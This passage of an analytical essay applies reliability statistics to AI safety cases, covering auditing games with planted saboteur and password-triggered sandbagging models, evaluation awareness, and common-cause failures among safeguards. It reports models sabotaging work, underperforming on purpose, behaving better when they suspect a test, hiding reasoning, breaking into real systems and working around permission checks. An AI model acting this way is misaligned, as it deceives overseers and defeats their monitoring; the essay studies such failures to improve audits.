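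The 29-crack check is hard to pass. A procedure that finds 95 percent of cracks has only a 23 percent chance of finding all 29, so a failure doesn't show that the procedure is bad. The check is easier to pass with larger cracks. On the curve above, inspectors would have a 70 percent chance of finding all 29 cracks of 4 mm, but we couldn't tell from that result how well they find 1 mm cracks, half of which they miss.

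The check also assumes that the test cracks resemble real ones. A saw cut is open with clean edges, but a crack from metal fatigue can be so tightly closed that dye doesn't enter it and sound passes through it. Engineers therefore often grow fatigue cracks in the laboratory by loading and unloading the metal thousands of times. Even a realistic set of test cracks can't measure the chance of finding a crack where inspectors never look.

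### Auditing exercises with planted flaws

AI researchers make positive controls by training a flaw into a model. In an auditing game, one team prepares the models and another tries to find the flaws without knowing how the models were trained.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran such a game at Anthropic with three saboteurs and two benign models. They trained the saboteurs, all variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, to damage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide the damage. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge the results. He classified all five models correctly and gave each saboteur a more than 97 percent chance of being one.

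The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always picked up the sabotage by the other two, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into one report. The human found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A developer who measured the detection rate with a human in the loop therefore can't quote the same rate after handing the audit over to the agent.

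In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave the auditors a much harder task. Two of their five models were sandbagging. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated a much smaller model unless the prompt contained a password. One, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of test, and the other, Oak, only on hacking tasks. Oak's password was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the description of its tools. The three benign models were included to provoke false alarms. One used too many double negatives, another switched languages while reasoning, and the third was a small model padded with extra layers to make it look large.

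After 160 person-hours, the auditors had flagged four of the five models and cleared only Cedar, which was sandbagging. In a second phase, they could also train the models. They then caught Cedar and cleared one benign model, but wrongly dropped their suspicion of Oak, and their final verdicts were right for two of the five models. Later analysis suggested that they would have caught Oak with enough time to train it on a hacking example.

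Training was the most useful method. A single correct example of the task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. A developer can train a model this way before every capability test without knowing whether it is sandbagging, which raises the chance that the test catches a dangerous model. An improvement doesn't prove sandbagging, since some benign models improved too. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag without having been trained to.

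The February edition of Anthropic's risk report uses results like these to support its claim that the company's methods catch "at least the large majority of concerning behaviors studied". Besides the saboteurs, it cites an automated audit that identified seven of ten quirks that researchers had given Claude models through their instructions. One of the three misses was a form of passive sandbagging on research, which the company considers relevant to its main risks. The report also cites four variants of Claude Sonnet 4 that became subtly misaligned under realistic versions of its own training. The audit rated all four as less aligned than their baselines.

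| Exercise | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Lowest detection probability at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 37% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, agent alone | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 1.7% |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 2.5% |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2.5% |
| Anthropic, quirks | 7 of 10 | Not given | 39% |
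| Anthropic, Sonnet 4 variants | 4 of 4 | Depends on the threshold | 47% |

The last column treats each planted flaw as an independent trial, which is generous when they all share a base model and were trained in similar ways. Even so, no exercise comes close to the engineers' standard of 90 percent. The game with three saboteurs shows that the audit is better than guesswork, but not how much better. A test that flagged safe and dangerous models equally often would classify all five models correctly at most 3.5 percent of the time. With a detection probability of 37 percent and no false alarms, a pass would lower a reviewer's probability of danger only from 10 percent to 6.6 percent.

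For the Sonnet 4 variants, the number of false alarms depends on what counts as a flag. A brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four variants and, to a lesser degree, concerning behaviour in all four baselines. If any concerning behaviour counts, the audit flagged every variant and every baseline. Anthropic attributes the baselines' behaviour to how it trained them. Treutlein and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Their benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, and they say that better-behaved benign models would have made the saboteurs trivial to find.

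*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest thing to a probability-of-detection curve for AI audits. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, ranging from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's interests. They made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to confess, for 56 models in all. An auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt.

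With ordinary chat, the agent named the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool, which had another model generate varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 percent on average. The rate was about 85 percent for models trained on documents describing the behaviour, which implies about 31 percent for models trained on example conversations. In the worked example with a 10 percent starting probability, a model that passed would still have a 1.7 percent chance of being dangerous if the detection rate were 85 percent, and a 7.5 percent chance if it were 31 percent. A safety case that quotes the 58 percent figure therefore has to specify which kind of flaw the figure applies to, just as an engineer quoting a detection rate for cracks has to specify their length.

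These figures also differ somewhat from detection probabilities. An auditor might notice that something is wrong without identifying it, which would make the true detection rate higher. The benchmark also can't provide a false-alarm rate, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent isn't penalised for wrong guesses. That rate matters because one tool, which altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, often led them to admit to misalignment they didn't have. Finally, the 896 attempts with each tool cover only 14 behaviours, so 896 overstates the sample size for a claim about the next hidden behaviour, which depends mostly on those 14.

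Sheshadri and colleagues also describe an auditing game, published by Marks and colleagues in 2025, in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. All four teams examined the same model, so the result measures how much teams differ but counts as only one trial for a claim about other hidden objectives.

### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

A flaw planted in an AI model may be easier or harder to find than one that emerges on its own, and researchers give reasons for both. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted flaws may be easier to find, because narrow training of the kind they used changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a flaw that emerges over the whole of training could be more diffuse. Treutlein and colleagues learned the aims of some of their saboteur models by writing the start of a reply for them or by reading their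 private reasoning. They suspect that these methods may work only on models trained the way theirs were, although they also found acts of sabotage without relying on them. Anthropic acknowledges in its February report that its exercises used weaker models than the one it was assessing, Claude Opus 4.6.

Taylor and colleagues give reasons why planted flaws may be harder to find than real ones. Their red team trained sandbagging directly into the models and designed it to defeat the auditors. Such a model can underperform without reasoning about it, while a model that decided for itself to sandbag might plan this in its written reasoning, where a monitor could read it. But they add that a real sandbagger could adapt to attempts to restore its performance, which theirs could not. So even for sandbagging alone, it is uncertain whether tests with planted flaws overestimate or underestimate the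 chance of catching real ones.

Flaws that nobody planted provide some evidence about whether a test would catch a dangerous model. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed the four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It found that the models tended to explain away signs that the targets were real, and that they took reckless actions to finish the task. Earlier audits had reported milder forms of both traits but had not warned of misalignment this severe. The models had not tried to conceal evidence of what they did. The audits missed the problem because the company had never run an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

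That is the equivalent of a crack in a place the inspector never examined, and it suggests dividing the detection probability into two factors:

detection probability = chance that the test creates the revealing situation × chance that the auditor recognises the flaw there

Auditing games mostly measure the second factor, the chance that auditors recognise a flaw when it appears, because the planners make sure that the tests can trigger the flaw. Suppose auditors recognise 90 percent of the flaws that appear, but the test triggers only 30 percent of flaws. The detection probability is then 27 percent, and a pass in the worked example leaves a 7.9 percent chance of danger instead of 1.2 percent. A model that recognises the test and behaves well would further reduce the first factor, the chance that the flaw appears. The check on the step from test conditions to deployment covers that problem.

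Developers can also use real failures as positive controls. Anthropic ran several monitors over the transcripts of its incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the most serious incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, because they also accepted its repeated assertions that the environment was simulated. The flaws in these controls are real, but a collection of past incidents contains only failures that somebody noticed, so monitors will tend to do better on it than on failures that remain hidden. Developers who design a monitor in response to one incident need to test it on a different one.

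Until there are more such cases, a reviewer can account for doubt about whether planted flaws resemble natural ones in the calculation. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of planted flaws, and the reviewer thinks it is equally likely to catch 90 percent or 20 percent of natural ones. The average detection probability is then 55 percent, and a model that passes has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, about four times the chance calculated from planted flaws alone.

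### Uplift trials and their statistical power

A human-uplift trial measures whether an AI model helps people do something dangerous. Researchers give the model to a random half of the participants and compare the two groups. The trial's detection probability is its statistical power, the chance of a significant result if the model helps by a given amount. Its false-alarm rate is the significance level, usually 5 percent. If the power is 90 percent, a null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11. If the power is 36 percent, the ratio is 0.67, and a null result is weak evidence.

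*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked without human guidance on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which four of the 77 with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

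The researchers had planned for far more completions, with 18.8 percent succeeding without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Those rates would have given the trial about 90 percent power. In the internet group, only 6.6 percent succeeded. With that baseline, the power was about 36 percent if AI doubles the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to 12.3 percent, and about 73 percent if AI triples the odds, which would raise it to 17.4 percent.

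| True effect of AI on the odds of success | Power | Likelihood ratio of "not significant" | Likelihood ratio of the actual counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles them | 36% | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Triples them | 73% | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Both ratios compare the stated effect with no effect. The ratio in the last column is lower because the AI group did slightly worse than the other group. If AI really helped, that result would be less likely than a small, non-significant lead. The calculation uses the success rate without AI that best fits the data under each hypothesis. Someone who started by giving equal chances to a doubling and to no effect would end with a 30 percent probability of a doubling. If the trial had had its planned 90 percent power to detect a doubling, knowing only that the result was not significant would have lowered that probability to 10 percent.

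Hong and colleagues report a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the two success rates. This excludes a threefold increase in the success rate, but not a doubling or a fall to a quarter. The trial is more informative about the absolute success rate. Four successes out of 77 put the rate with AI at no more than about 13 percent, well below the 27 percent that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted. A developer could cite the trial as evidence that mid-2025 models would not get a quarter of such novices through the core tasks, but it is much weaker evidence that they would not double a small number of successes.

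Other measures in the trial suggest some benefit from AI. In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 stages. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, and it assumes the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for another. A safety case that cites the trial is incomplete unless it reports the null result, the 1.42 estimate and the interval, which includes both no effect and a large one.

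The null result also applies only to the models and users of that summer, and models have improved greatly since then. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case for frontier models. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and heavier users did no better than light ones, so more skilled users might have got more help.

If the success rate without AI is again 6.6 percent, a larger trial with roughly 440 people in each group would have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Counting completed steps as well as finished workflows would reduce the number of people needed, because more participants would contribute information. Researchers could also add a third group that works with an expert tutor, as a positive control. If tutored novices finished no more often than the others, the trial would have shown that eight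 weeks is too short, or the tasks too hard, to reveal help from any source.

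## Checking the step from test conditions to deployment

A test with a high detection probability in the laboratory can still give the wrong failure rate for a released model. Users send different kinds of inputs than testers do, and in different proportions, and the model may behave differently when its inputs resemble a test. A safety case that applies a test result to deployment therefore needs an argument that the result holds there.

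### The operational profile

Reliability engineers describe real use by an operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions that a system meets in actual use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, use it to define the failure rate of an image classifier as the probability that it mislabels the next random input:

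failure rate in use = sum over all inputs of [probability that the input comes next × (1 if the system fails on it, 0 if not)]

The failure rate depends on the users as well as the system. A translation program that makes a serious error in 10 percent of contracts and 0.1 percent of menus is much less reliable for a law firm translating contracts than for a tourist reading menus.

Statistical testing draws its trials from the profile so that each trial has the same chance of failing as a real use. Testers looking for faults may instead try every combination of conditions about equally often, so the share of their trials that fail doesn't estimate how often the system will fail in real use.

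*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94 percent. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 percent. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the program would be right 90.7 percent of the time. Both testers counted correctly, but neither figure gives the accuracy a German customer needs, because the test sets had a different mix of cats and dogs.

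### The linking assumption

Suppose a model fails on every request in Portuguese and on no others. A test with only English prompts will find no failures, whether it uses 520 prompts or 520 million. If nearly all users write in Portuguese, the failure rate in use is close to 100 percent. Kaur makes the general argument that the failures may all occur on inputs that are very rare in the test but make up almost all of use. A test that finds no failures therefore puts no upper bound on failures in use unless the safety case adds a linking assumption, which states how the test relates to deployment.

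The assumption that links test results to deployment can be stated exactly. Suppose that no kind of input is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, and that the model responds to the same input the same way in both. The failure rate in deployment is then at most ten times the rate under test, so the bound of 0.57 percent from 520 prompts without a failure becomes 5.7 percent. If another 2 percent of deployment inputs are of kinds that the test left out entirely, the bound rises to 7.7 percent. An author who quotes 0.57 percent for deployment is assuming that the factor is one and that the test left nothing out.

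Kaur also measured how far two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from real use by comparing their prompts with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure compared the distinctive words in each text, and the other compared embeddings. Benchmark prompts had similarities of 0.18 and 0.19 to each other, but only 0.057 and 0.055 to the user queries. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the queries, so good results on both don't provide two separate pieces of evidence about deployment.

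Kaur acknowledges that the comparison is limited because the queries come from ordinary use, and a collection of harmful requests ought to look different from ordinary queries. The benchmarks could be far from ordinary queries and still close to what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Even with such a collection, a similarity score would not supply the factor of ten in the bound above, because two prompts can share nearly all their words and get opposite responses.

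### Reweighting test results

If the tester knows the profile, the results can be adjusted to it. The tester sorts the trials into classes, measures a failure rate in each and weights the rates by how common the classes are in use:

failure rate in use = sum over classes of (share of use × failure rate in the class)

In an invented example, a tester sends a model 1,000 harmful requests. The shares in the last column come from the developer's logs of similar requests to an earlier model.

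| Class | Test requests | Failures | Failure rate | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, in English | 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 40% |
| Short, in other languages | 150 | 3 | 2% | 30% |
| Late in a long conversation | 50 | 2 | 4% | 30% |

The plain failure rate is 0.9 percent, and the reweighted rate is 2.0 percent (0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2). Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If the trials are independent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) rises from 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, and most of the new standard error comes from the 50 long conversations. If the tester had divided the 1,000 requests in proportion to use, the standard error would have been about 0.44 points.

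The method also requires the trials within each class to represent that class. They do if the tester sampled inputs the way users would send them, or if every input in the class has about the same chance of failing. Wiesbrock recommends dividing the classes until the second condition is likely to hold, but concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources. Dividing the classes also leaves fewer trials in each, and eventually none in some.

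Reweighting cannot estimate the failure rate for a class without trials. Suppose that in a tenth of real use the model is connected to tools, which the tester never tried. The overall failure rate in use is then 1.8 percent from the tested classes plus a tenth of the unknown failure rate with tools, so it could be anywhere from 1.8 to 11.8 percent. An analyst who drops the untested class and scales the others up to 100 percent gets 2.0 percent. This assumes that the model fails as often with tools as without them.

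An exercise in Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview shows how an audit can miss such a class. Researchers had trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after several sessions that shared the same memory file, and the audit did not detect the flaw. Anthropic replies that its monitoring does detect the behaviour, and that its own staff don't currently use models in a way that triggers it. A similar flaw in a real model would therefore do harm only if that use changed, for instance with a new tool. The reply is reasonable, but it is a claim about the operational profile and would no longer hold once someone introduced such a tool.

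Attackers cause a different problem because they choose their inputs. Once they learn that long conversations work best, they will use only those, and in the example their success rate will be 4 percent per request instead of 2.0 percent. For a claim about attackers, the safety case should use an upper bound on the failure rate of the class where that rate is highest, and the bound should account for the small number of trials in that class.

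### Combining the profile with robustness evidence

Zhao and colleagues extend the profile to account for machine-learning systems' sensitivity to tiny input changes, which can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A classifier may label a test image correctly but mislabel nearly identical images that the camera will also produce. An accuracy test with only one image of each kind will miss these errors.

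Their method estimates the profile from data collected in operation and measures robustness in small regions around images. The quantity they need is the probability that the classifier gives the *correct* label to a random input from the region, which they call astuteness. Plain robustness means only that the label stays the same, and a classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust. The failure rate is then

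failure rate in use = sum over regions of [share of use × (1 − astuteness)]

They demonstrated the approach on simulated underwater vehicles. The following example uses invented numbers and groups the regions by visibility. Clear water accounts for 70 percent of the camera's images, and the classifier is wrong on 0.1 percent of them. Murky water accounts for 25 percent, with an error rate of 1 percent, and near-darkness for 5 percent, with an error rate of 20 percent. The overall error rate is 0.07 + 0.25 + 1.0, or about 1.3 percent, and about three quarters of it comes from near-darkness, the condition the vehicle meets least often. This breakdown shows an engineer where more testing or a restriction on use would help most.

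The method works for images because, in the datasets researchers have examined, images of different objects are much further apart than the width of the regions. Every image in a region therefore has the same correct label, and a computer can score thousands of variants against it. Text is different because changing one word can make a harmless request harmful. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording can change a language model's failure rate by several orders of magnitude. A tester can still follow the same structure by weighting families of requests by how often people make them and trying many wordings in each, but a grader has to score every response.

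### When the model recognises the test

Reweighting corrects for differences in the inputs, and assumes that the model treats the same input the same way in a test and in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, can break that assumption. If s is the share of conversations in which the model suspects a test, then

failure rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it does not)

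Suppose a model never fails when it suspects a test and fails 1 percent of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test conversations, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.04 percent. If it suspects a test in only 10 percent of real conversations, its failure rate in deployment is 0.9 percent, more than 20 times higher. But if it also suspects a test in 96 percent of real conversations, the two rates are equal. So a reviewer who reads that a model often recognises tests also needs to know how often it mistakes real use for a test, and how much its behaviour changes when it suspects one.

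More tests don't solve the problem, just as more searches don't help when one hidden ability can defeat them all. Kaur points out that if a model follows one policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, all the tests together can't reveal more about its safety than that policy does.

Recent measurements of evaluation awareness are high. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

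A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, let alone acting on it. A reviewer who fears that any such thought changes behaviour can count only the runs without one. If 96 percent of the runs in a 500-run test with no failures contained such a thought, only 20 would count, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.6 percent to 14 percent. Even this assumes that the model had no suspicions in those 20 runs that it didn't write down.

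A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed awareness of them in only 2.3 percent of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72 and 11 percent. Anyone who tracked only the disclosures would have concluded that the problem was shrinking, even though the newer model was better at recognising tests.

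AISI's December study also shows how much a model can do without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning. AISI tested this only by instructing them to do so, and has no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

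### How far awareness changes behaviour

Anthropic has tried to detect evaluation awareness that affects a model's choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness is connected to a concrete choice. The blogger cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

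The score doesn't show whether the model chose better or worse than it otherwise would have. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, so readers can't adjust their confidence in the audit. The 43 percent figure shows that suspicion matters in many test conversations, but the formula above requires the two failure rates.

An experiment that changes a model's awareness of being evaluated, but not the task, comes closer to measuring how that awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic inhibited Mythos Preview's internal representations associated with evaluation awareness and repeated its behavioural audits. Cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse increased modestly, while the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a similar pattern in other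 models, where covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed awareness and fell when they added it.

The size of such an effect depends on how much awareness the researchers removed. Suppose inhibition cuts the share of conversations in which the model suspects a test from 90 to 45 percent, and the failure rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 percent. If the inhibition changed nothing else, the formula gives a failure rate of about 1.1 percent for a model with no suspicion, more than twice the original measurement. A safety case that cites such an experiment should therefore report the awareness that remained as well as the change in behaviour.

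Anthropic argues that awareness only partly weakens its assessments. Its main evidence comes from monitored pilot use by its own staff, which it calls "inherently immune" to the problem because the work is real. Pilot use rarely covers more extreme situations, so for those it relies on the inhibition experiments as support. It judges from both that the risk of awareness undermining its conclusions is low. It concedes that it has no direct evidence that inhibition would reliably expose this kind of misalignment, and that it did not use the technique in its most realistic audits.

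The defence is strong for the use it covers, because real coding sessions with a company's employees represent that use without a linking assumption. Applying the results to outside customers still requires one, and pilot use contains few of the rare, high-stakes opportunities that matter most in a safety case about catastrophe. The defence also depends on monitors being able to see misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves only when it expects to escape notice would leave a clean record in pilot use, although Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its earlier models could have kept this up without some visible failure.

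Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers concluded Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not being malicious when it behaved better under test, since people also behave better when someone is watching. This may be true, but if a model behaves better when watched, for whatever reason, the failure rate measured in tests will be lower than the rate when it is unwatched.

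Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of AISI's simulated hacking runs, while its successors almost never did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the evaluation. The improvement should carry over to deployment if it came from training, but much of it could disappear if it came from recognising the evaluation. The counts from those runs can't show which explanation is right, because either would produce the same results.

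A model can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic reports that in four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently decided that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A reviewer who discounts every failure in which the model suspected a test would discard the evidence that predicted these incidents.

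### Production-like tests

The most direct way to support a linking assumption is to make the test more like deployment. Anthropic's automated investigator can now give the tested model real tools on isolated computers, copies of the company's internal code and the beginnings of actual user sessions. Anthropic expects this to make some investigations more realistic, but in April it had not measured the gain in realism and largely did not rely on it.

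Testers can measure how realistic their tests are by mixing equal numbers of test and deployment transcripts, removing the labels, and asking the model to sort them. Accuracy near 50 percent suggests that the model can't tell them apart. Accuracy of 80 percent means that the tests contain clues, which the testers can look for and remove. Since the model could sort badly on purpose, they should also train a separate classifier on the same task. Even if the transcripts are indistinguishable, the tests cover only the kinds of use that the testers copied, so this check doesn't replace comparing the tests with the operational profile.

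### Monitoring and comparing predictions

After release, a developer can sample from the profile itself. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and automated agents that search for misbehaviour. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that internal monitoring detected the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored completions.

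The rate also depends on the trial unit. If a long task takes 200 completions and each case falls in a different task, 0.01 percent of completions is 2 percent of tasks. The 0.01 percent also includes only the cases the monitor detected. By the rule of three, ruling out a true rate above 0.01 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 independent completions without a detected case, or about 50,000 if the monitor detects only 60 percent of cases.

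A developer learns more by predicting the event's rate before release. The prediction should name the event, the trial unit, the profile and the monitor that will count the events, so that nobody can redefine them afterwards. Suppose the reweighted test results imply that the monitor will flag two completions in 10,000. The developer should then expect about 20 flags in the first 100,000 completions. A count of 24 is well within chance variation. A count of 60 is practically impossible if the completions are independent and the prediction is right, so either some part of the linking assumption is wrong or the flags are clustered. Before blaming the test, the developer should check whether most of the flags came from one customer's automated system.

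An author can then use the ratio of observed to predicted failures to correct the next forecast. If the observed rates for five earlier models were between 0.8 and 4 times the predicted rates, the author has some basis for multiplying the next prediction by 4. However, five models from one company share many methods, and a new kind of use could push the ratio outside that range.

Developers can check predictions against deployment results only for events that are common enough to count. They cannot wait for several catastrophes to test a prediction about them. They can track milder events instead, such as attempts to get round a permission check, but the safety case then needs another linking assumption, about how often a mild event would turn into a severe one.

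## Checking independence between safeguards

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. The model may refuse a harmful request, a filter may block it, and a monitor may flag the conversation afterwards. An author may multiply the safeguards' miss rates to estimate the chance that all of them fail, or multiply a misaligned model's chances of escaping notice each time it misbehaves to estimate the chance that it is never caught. Both calculations assume independence. If that assumption is wrong, they usually make the system look safer than it is.

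### The beta factor

If three safeguards each miss 10 percent of attacks and their misses are independent, an attack gets past all three 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a cause that defeats all three, such as a language that none of them handles well, that cause alone lets through 1 percent of attacks. Independent misses add another 0.07 percent, for a total of about 1.1 percent, eleven times the rate under full independence.

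Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or shared weakness defeats several safeguards at once. The simplest method that nuclear risk analysts use for it is the beta factor, where β is the share of each component's failures that have a common cause. For n safeguards that each miss a share q of attacks,

probability that all miss ≈ β × q + [(1 − β) × q]^n

With a miss rate of 10 percent, the formula gives these results:

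| β | Two safeguards | Three safeguards | Five safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Adding safeguards can't bring the joint miss rate below β × q. Improving each safeguard may not lower that minimum either. If a developer halves each safeguard's miss rate to 5 percent by fixing only the unrelated misses, the common cause still lets through 1 percent of attacks. The beta factor rises from 10 to 20 percent, and an author who kept the old value would report a joint miss rate of 0.5 percent, half the true one.

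Analysts of US nuclear plants mostly use more detailed versions of this method. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that estimates the share of failure events that disable exactly two components at once, exactly three, and so on. The estimates come from a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and analysts update them every five years. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, about 1.1 percent of failure events disable two pumps at once. Since each of those events counts as two pump failures, the beta factor is about 2.1 percent. Among failures with an environmental cause, such as debris or extreme temperature, the share of double failures is 3.5 percent.

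AI developers don't have decades of shared failure records, and even the nuclear industry is running short of data. The database contains about 33 common-cause events a year for 1997–2001 but only about three a year for 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues expect the estimates to become harder to make. An author with no evidence about dependence can claim only that the safeguards together miss no more attacks than the best one does alone, or 10 percent in the example.

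### Separately written programs

Safeguards built by different people do not necessarily fail independently. Software engineers once hoped for such independence when they proposed having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions on each answer. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people have started experimenting with it again, now that language models have made programs easy to write.

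The classic test of the idea is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and checked the answers against a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

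Six of the programs never failed in the million tests, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. The gap is much wider for three or more programs, which should have failed together less than once but did so 704 times. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

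Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than others. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Another Irvine program failed 260 times but never on the same input as any Virginia program. Average dependence is therefore a poor guide to any particular pair of safeguards.

A system that needed only one of two programs to be right would still have failed roughly 50 times less often than a single program. Averaged over all the pairs, both programs failed on about 13 inputs in a million, while a single program failed on about 700. These figures give a beta factor of just under 2 percent, but the pairs failed together more than 30 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. When each component rarely fails, multiplying the failure rates greatly underestimates how often components fail together, even if the beta factor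 is small.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers at limited precision. More than one student overlooked a way that three points can lie on a straight line. The specification did not cause either mistake. Even the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others.

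The programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had already written in the original paper that the result might not extend to other programs and didn't mean that the method never works. For a safety case, the experiment is strong evidence that separate development doesn't guarantee independence, but it doesn't provide a beta factor for AI safeguards.

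### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even though their authors never spoke. Let θ be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on a given input. If two programs come from programmers picked at random, then

probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

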